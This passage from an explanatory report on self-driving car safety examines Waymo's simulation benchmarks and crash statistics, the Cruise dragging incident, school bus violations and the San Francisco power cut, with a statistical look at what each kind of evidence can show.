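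Finally, the engineers count all collisions and those that risk serious injury. A collision with an adult pedestrian falls in the second count if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10%, but for a child the threshold is 1.5%. The engineers total both counts within groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. The software passes only if it does at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad results with cyclists.

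The test for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software passed. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the groups' scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the software came to failing in any group.

To check the simulator, the engineers repeated about 70 scenarios on a track and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. They could run these track tests only with soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, so the check provides little evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios.

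NIEON's results can also shift when the software changes. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked early where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. NIEON starts from the Waymo car's behaviour, so its results changed too, and in the comparison with NIEON the new version looked worse by only one collision. Kusano and colleagues considered the early braking more cautious and kept it. They noticed the change because they also compared the two versions directly, which a company should always do.

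### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 and put Waymo's software in place of one driver at a time.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
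|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three cases with no change, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Software that obeys speed limits and can't get drunk will not repeat the mistakes of speeding or drunk drivers, but it may make others that no human made in Chandler. Scanlon and colleagues warn that these crashes may not represent those that driverless cars would have. They also simulated only one outcome for each case, and the police records they used left some details uncertain.

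The drivers in those crashes were also a weak benchmark, since police reported that many were impaired. In 2022 the team ran NIEON through the 16 simulations in which the Waymo car needed to brake or swerve urgently. According to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, the software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

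A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better than an attentive human in emergencies. But the comparison may understate the software's contribution, because NIEON also gets the benefit of the software's earlier driving. In 20 of the 32 crashes the software avoided as the responding driver, that earlier driving had kept it out of the emergency altogether.

These results describe software that is now several years old. Scanlon and colleagues republished the second study in 2026 with the same figures, so it still doesn't describe Waymo's current software. For common kinds of crash, the record of Waymo's driverless cars is now better evidence than either study.

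### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can pass every scenario in its collection without learning anything about dangers outside it. But it can estimate how often its cars will meet a new kind of danger from how often they still do so in testing. Ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species, and use an estimate that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes:

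$$\text{chance that the next event is of a new kind}\approx\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{events recorded}}.$$

Suppose safety drivers record 500 dangerous events, and engineers sort them into kinds, 30 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then 30/500, or 6%. An event picked at random from the 500 has a 6% chance of having no match among the other 499, and the next event should have about the same chance of having no match among the 500.

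If the cars meet a dangerous event every 10,000 miles, they will meet a new kind of dangerous event about every 167,000 miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would at first meet about 12 new kinds each week.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies the same ratio to decisions about releasing software. It describes the ratio as cautious, because a kind of event seen only once raises the estimate even if no unseen kinds remain. The estimate is indeed too high on average, but in a small sample it can be too low by chance. If a company has recorded six events, two each of three kinds, the estimate is zero, even though six events can hardly rule out a fourth kind.

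A related formula predicts how many new kinds will appear in further driving. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* reports that it works well until the further observations outnumber those in the first sample, after which it can become unstable. A company therefore can't reliably use a small pilot to predict what a fleet a hundred times larger will encounter.

In slides for a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) shows why the number of kinds of surprise matters. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. The table shows what to expect after a billion miles if surprises occur at random.

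| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

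The two cars have the same safety record, but testing and repair would make one of them far safer and barely improve the other. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when there are many very rare dangers, a company may not be able to afford to find enough of them. The company may have fixed every danger it knows about and still have weak grounds for removing the safety driver.

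Testing a danger also takes more than one example of it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recordings a collection needs to include every type of scenario above a chosen frequency. If a type makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, about 3,000 random recordings give a 95% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of including all of 100 such types, a company would need about 7,600. Even then, it might have only one example of some types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a measure that also counts situations with too few examples to support a reliable result.

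Waymo's figures from San Francisco and Phoenix show how large the gap can be. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a safety driver had taken over after another road user started a conflict. Of these, 106 (25%) had no counterpart in the scenario collection, including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the collection already covered most situations. They added the missing ones and expect the collection to converge on a representative set. A regulator could test that expectation by asking what share of the next batch is missing from the collection. If 299 further conflicts all matched existing scenarios, Waymo could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conflicts were missing.

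The estimate depends on how engineers sort events and how hard they look for them. If they put every conflict with a pedestrian into one category, they will soon stop finding new kinds. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, but only if the company is really looking for them. The estimate also applies only where the company collected the events, so it does not show how many new dangers a vehicle would face in a city with snow.

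### Simulators and the developer's choices

Waymo built the simulator, chose the scenarios and wrote the model of the human driver, so an error in its assumptions could affect both the test and the standard for passing it.

The scenarios favour emergencies that an attentive person would handle some of the time. Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many very easy or impossible ones, because these would not separate good drivers from bad. This makes sense for measuring emergency skills, but driving software may also fail in situations that people find easy. Waymo looks for those failures in other tests, such as replaying large amounts of ordinary driving. Waymo does not weight the emergency scenarios by how often they occur, so a pass does not translate into a crash rate.

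Simulated sensor data may be cleaner than real data, and simulated people may behave too predictably. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on finding or generating unusual driving situations. It lists unrealistic scenarios and the gap between simulators and roads among the limitations. It also points out that leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

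Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that link scenario databases so that users can search them all at once. A regulator could use such a system to choose tests that the developer has not seen, which would reduce the developer's control over the test. Even the linked databases will have gaps, however, because the number of possible scenarios is "virtually infinite".

### Letting a program search

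Engineers can also have a program search for dangerous situations. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) fills simulated roads with traffic based on recorded human driving, then makes some road users behave dangerously. Each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, if a vehicle comes within 20 metres of another moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly, the program may cause a rear-end collision. A learning algorithm adjusts how often such behaviour occurs, so the car under test meets more danger than it would on a real road.

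Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating a crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. With that speedup, the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 simulated miles.

If researchers make jaywalking 1,000 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash should count as a thousandth of a crash in the estimated crash rate. Any mistake about the real frequency of jaywalking therefore carries over into that rate. The program can find combinations that nobody planned, such as a cyclist swerving beside a lane closure. But it builds them from behaviours that engineers have described or that appear in its data, so it may never produce a danger missing from both.

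### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and about a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

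*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. The car stopped only because its software detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

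A human driver might also have hit the pedestrian. She re-entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but few people react that quickly. A cautious driver might have slowed earlier on seeing someone stranded in the next lane. The Cruise car had instead accelerated while she was still crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

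There is much less doubt about what a person would have done after the impact. Exponent concluded that an alert, attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

Ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 5 million test miles would have had a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision. Cruise employees called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

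But testers could have found the fault without imagining that sequence, by placing a dummy low on the ground in front of a car on a track, letting the car hit it, and checking whether the car stayed still. A person can end up under a car in many ways, and testers don't have to predict them all if they start with something the car does, such as moving after a collision, and look for conditions that would make it dangerous.

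California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Two days later the company stopped all its driverless cars, and in November it recalled the software in 950 of them. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also investigated whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, after reports of two crashes and of two cars encroaching on people in crosswalks (NHTSA's summary of the investigation also describes the recall). Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff.

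### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo's cars had trouble with a much more ordinary situation, a stopped school bus. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Austin's school district counted 19 such incidents in the first months of the school year.

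An attentive driver who knew the law would have stopped. Some drivers don't, so a fair human benchmark would be the share of drivers who illegally pass the same buses. Tech Brew (2026) notes that cars meet school buses too often for these situations to count as edge cases, the industry's term for unusual situations. Waymo could have tested this behaviour repeatedly on a track or with a supervised car on school mornings.

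A good crash record would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin, because a car can do this many times without hitting anyone. Koopman and Widen had used a hypothetical fleet that harmed children around school buses to explain why fewer deaths overall might not be enough. Waymo's cars removed a protection that children rely on when they step into the road, though they did not harm any children in Austin.

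Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025. The school district said that at least five of the incidents happened after Waymo reported updating the software to address the problem. A repair therefore needs its own test. If cars had been passing 1 in 20 stopped buses, the new software would have to stop correctly for 59 buses in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it had a lower failure rate.

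In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, this is strong evidence that the car braked well. But federal investigators also asked whether the car had been driving cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time. The model can't be used to judge that, because it starts from the car's own speed, and a careful person might have been driving at 10 mph.

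### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic, as Yoshida recounts in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

A human driver would normally treat a dark signal as a stop sign, wait for a turn and drive on. Waymo said its cars could do this too and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Requests arrived from across the city at once, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

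The staff could not simply take the wheel, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) make clear in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such an arrangement can fail. A company has 1,000 cars and 15 assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car makes one request an hour, which keeps about eight assistants busy. During a power cut, each car makes a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 1,800 requests an hour, enough to keep only 300 cars moving at a time. The other 700 stand still, and each waits about 23 minutes for an answer.

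No number of tests with a single car at a dark signal would reveal this problem. Nor would a pilot with 30 cars, because 15 assistants could easily handle their requests. The company would need to send its assistants simulated requests from the whole fleet and measure how long the cars wait. The test should include delays and lost connections, since an emergency can disrupt phone networks too.

The answers may also get worse under load. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible reasons why an automated private car can't continue and has to stop, from a sensor fault to a flood. The right way to restart depends on the reason. A remote operator may have little to do for hours, then have to understand several stopped cars at once from incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely and find that existing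 rules give little guidance on how a stopped car should return to traffic.

After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for remote assistance, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" and argues that the industry needs to take its effectiveness more seriously.

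In the Cruise crash, the car moved before anyone could advise it, whereas Waymo's cars waited too long for advice. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. A company that tests only for dangerous movement or only for blocked roads could make the other problem more likely, so it needs to test for both after every change to the rules for stopping.

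### Why a few incidents don't give a rate

A crash table would record the Cruise case as one collision with a pedestrian, started by another driver. The investigation also found that the software misread the impact, the car moved without human advice, and help arrived too late. Engineers need those details to find other situations where the same fault could hurt someone.

The details of a crash do not show how often that kind of crash will happen. If a fleet has one such crash in 5 million miles, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000, a more than 200-fold spread. Cruise's estimate, which also drew on past driving and simulations, still covered a tenfold range.

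The range also depends on what counts as the same kind of crash. It is extremely rare for another car to throw a pedestrian under a robotaxi. It may be less rare for a robotaxi to move while someone is underneath it, and less rare still for one to misjudge a collision. Investigators who choose the category after seeing the crash can make the rate look higher or lower.

Incident counts also often lack a denominator. Austin's 19 incidents would mean a 1% failure rate if Waymo's cars had met 1,900 stopped buses, but 10% if they had met 190. A regulator should ask for both the violations that the district's cameras recorded and Waymo's own logs, which could show how often its cars stopped correctly.

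Companies may also leave out the most important part of an incident. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the video Cruise showed journalists ended at impact. According to Koopman, more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of these discussions. Regulators therefore need the original recordings and logs, not just the company's account.

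A regulator can still act on a single incident without knowing how often such incidents happen. Every Cruise car with the affected software had the same fault, so repeating the crash conditions in a simulator could show that the whole fleet was at risk. Waiting for enough crashes to calculate a precise rate would have exposed more people to a danger that engineers already knew how to reproduce.

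## Crash records of driverless cars

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how far the cars drove. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that regularly publishes its driverless mileage, so it has the only large public record of how cars perform after their safety drivers are removed. Its latest figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

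| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that other people caused. The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because the highest rate consistent with three crashes, at 95% confidence, is 13% of the human rate. Any serious doubt is therefore about how Waymo counts its own crashes and how it estimates the number human drivers would have had.

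### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as each of them. An analyst who compared its one crash in 100 miles with their one in 200 would wrongly conclude that it was twice as dangerous. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

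An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer on those measures than they are.

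Crash rates also vary within a city and tend to be higher in dense areas. Waymo therefore gives most weight to human crashes in the areas where its own cars drive most. In San Francisco, this produces a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, gives a figure of 1.27. The IIHS study did not correct for unreported crashes, but removing that correction from Waymo's figure only lowers it to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas as well as the city.

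Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, since its cars spent most of the years covered in the city itself. The IIHS figure also relies on an official estimate of miles driven around San Francisco that jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error. Still, the benchmark changes the size of the advantage so much that regulators should ask for the results with and without the weighting.

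### Conditions and drivers that the benchmark leaves out

None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the benchmark covers driving in snow. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways.

Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison understates how safe they are. But the cars could also have more trouble in the dark, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing the miles driven at night.

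The benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's cars affect overall road safety, but a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober, attentive driver may gain less. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A trained safety driver in the same car would be an even harder benchmark. Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so outsiders can't compare the crash rates of its driverless and supervised cars. The record is strong evidence for replacing ordinary human drivers with these cars, but it does not show whether a safety driver would have made them safer. The cars could also request help from remote assistants, so a company with fewer or slower assistants might not match the record.

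The count leaves out some harm. Police records generally omit vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo excludes crashes in which its own car made no contact. If a Waymo car stopped suddenly and the two cars behind it swerved into each other, the crash would not count. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get one in time. Only three serious crashes are on record, so three more confirmed by late reports would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

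### Cities

The table shows how much can be concluded from the serious-injury figures in each area. It treats the human benchmark as exact, and the expected numbers come from Waymo's rounded rates and percentages. The last column gives the highest Waymo rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, as a share of the human rate.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes that occurred | Chance of so few at the human rate | Highest plausible rate |
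|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Under 0.01% | 19% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | About 0.1% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | Under 0.01% | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% | 158% |

Waymo reports "100% fewer" serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so cars that were no safer would be extremely unlikely to have none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and equally dangerous cars would have none about 15% of the time, since $e^{-1.9}\approx 0.15$. A single serious crash would lower the reduction from 100% to 47% in Atlanta, but only to 90% in Los Angeles.

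The evidence was even weaker three months earlier, when Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. At the human crash rate, 1.2 would be expected over that distance, and there would be a 30% chance of seeing none. About 13.6 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance by the end of the year.

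Less severe crashes are common enough that the difference between Waymo and human drivers is already clear in Atlanta. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes there, and human drivers would have had about 56.

Across the five areas, Waymo's injury rate varies much less than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the benchmarks differ so much.

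Austin had the highest rate of reported crashes in Jang's insurance calculations, so its low injury rate is somewhat reassuring. Austin's mileage has also grown faster than that of the other three cities in those calculations, which suggests that Jang's way of dividing up the miles overstated its crash rate.

### Crash types

Waymo also sorts injury crashes by type and by who was involved.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
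|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fall by much less and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

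Most of the crashes seem to involve another driver hitting a Waymo car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though the 95% interval for that figure runs from 65% less to 3% more. A safety driver could have prevented few of these crashes, as Waymo's re-runs of safety-driver interventions around Phoenix had already suggested. The cars may contribute to them by braking abruptly. If they did so often, other drivers would probably hit them from behind more often than they hit one another, and the IIHS figures show no sign of that.

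For two types of crash that set off an airbag, the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is not statistically significant. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and 19 crashes that followed an earlier collision, compared with 30 expected. The head-on figures are consistent with anything from two thirds fewer crashes to nearly a third more. A regulator who required proof of improvement for every type of crash would have to wait for more miles, even though there is no sign that the cars are worse.

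Crashes with cyclists are an example of how more data can settle such a question. Using data up to 2024, Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the estimate rested on three crashes and had a 95% interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later count of 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected, is far more informative. It also uses a different benchmark, so the extra miles may not explain the whole change.

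The crash totals don't show how safe the cars are for smaller groups, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs. Suppose that 2 of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected at the human rate would have involved people in wheelchairs. Even if Waymo's cars had injured none, human drivers would match that result by chance about 14% of the time. The pedestrian category also doesn't separate children from adults, and with only seven crashes in total, separating them would not help much.

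### Cars with nobody inside

A driverless car can crash with nobody inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove nearly half its California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those involving occupied cars.

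This helps to explain why injury crashes are rarer, but it can't explain most of the reduction. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

Empty miles matter more for Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injuries. Waymo bases this on an estimate that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, but people driving themselves would not have covered the empty miles. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty and every passenger would otherwise have driven, human drivers would have covered half the distance and had about 512 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183, or about 330 fewer, but they would not have had fewer front-to-rear crashes. Human taxi drivers cover empty miles too, so the true figure may lie between 330 and 841.

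### Checks by other researchers

Waymo produced most of this evidence itself, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The most useful check so far is the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, who started with the crash reports that all operators sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. For each of 736 crashes on public roads, the researchers read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

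Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes that injured someone were 81% less common. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but this came from two crashes in about half a million miles.

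The study's judgements are independent, but they rely on mileage and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests that such descriptions can mislead. Jang had an AI model read operators' descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7, apparently because the operators' wording misled it. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they too can only work with what the company wrote.

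Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can cover every operator. Among crashes of driverless cars, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on how Jang filtered the data. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% of the human share. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, another vehicle struck the automated car about eight times as often as the automated car struck the vehicle ahead. These results fit Waymo's, but a mix of crash types can't show that a car is safe, because a company that doubled its crashes of every type would have the same mix.

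Insurance claims offer a check that depends less on a company's own descriptions, because someone outside the company files them. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. As Jang's insurance paper recounts, they found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. With only two injury claims, the 92% figure is uncertain, but the true reduction was probably at least 75%.

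The study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's concern that an automated car might look safe only because it is new and has automatic emergency brakes. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent either.

### Deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful test. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it classified were fatal.

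The IIHS data give a rough benchmark for human drivers, who had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, counting a crash once for each vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would have about six in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes had been fatal, its total would still be lower, but human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. If none had been fatal, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

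Even six may be too high a benchmark. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower roads usually have fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo had driven by then. A large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but the reduction in deaths has not yet been measured.

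### Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

Comparable crash rates can't be calculated for companies other than Waymo, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive or whether a human was supervising, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. The IIHS sample included 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to police. Cruise may have driven much less than Waymo or nearly as much, so the crash counts alone can't show which company was safer.

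In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). If a notable incident means a crash with an injury, and the roads were like those Waymo uses in Austin, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, with about a 29% chance of having none. If it means a crash with a serious injury, human drivers would have about a 94% chance of having none, so Tesla's statement would be almost no evidence of safety.

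The company then launched the Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi. It was involved in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to an Electrek count relayed in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four happened during driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board. If the driverless Cybercabs had covered 100,000 miles, four crashes would be 40 per million miles, several times Waymo's rate, but if they had covered a million, the rate would be 4, a little below Waymo's.

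A critical blog post, Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), argues that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis and of its supervised cars have been growing faster than their mileage. The supervised cars have a human driver, so their record is weak evidence about the effect of removing the driver. A growing share of their driving has also been in cities, which could raise their crash rate even if the software had not become worse. The post also counts five interventions by remote operators. If those operators steered the cars, Tesla had moved part of its human fallback out of the car instead of removing it.

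Crash counts without mileage can mislead in Waymo's case too. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. Regulators could prevent much of this confusion by requiring every operator to report its miles by month and place, with and without a supervisor, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

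A new operator can't be expected to have a record like Waymo's before it removes its safety drivers, and Waymo didn't have one at that stage either. By the end of 2023, three years after opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, the company had covered about 10 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance.

### New cities and new software

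Waymo already carries the public in cities outside the five areas in the record, including Houston, Dallas and Nashville. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove its safety drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and it plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore. Denver gets snow, and people drive on the left in London and Singapore.

In its June release, Waymo quoted Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, who said that consistent results across locations help support the conclusions. In Atlanta, for example, injury crashes were far below the human rate as soon as Waymo had enough miles to report. But Waymo has only five successes, and it did not pick those areas at random, beginning in sunny Phoenix. Even if the choice had been random, the formula for a test with no failures would give 95% confidence only that its cars do worse than human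 drivers in fewer than 45% of cities.

The record also combines every version of the software since driverless service began. Most of it comes from recent versions, since Waymo's cars drove about four fifths of the miles after the end of 2024. The difference between Waymo's last two data releases suggests that injury crashes were still roughly 80% below the human benchmark in spring 2026, so there is no sign that the cars have become less safe.

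Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so it would soon notice some faults in a software update. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about 22 in four weeks instead of 11. If it doubled only the rate of serious crashes, Waymo would expect one about every 11 weeks instead of every 23, and might replace the software before there were enough crashes to detect the change.

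## Withdrawing the human in stages and auditing afterwards

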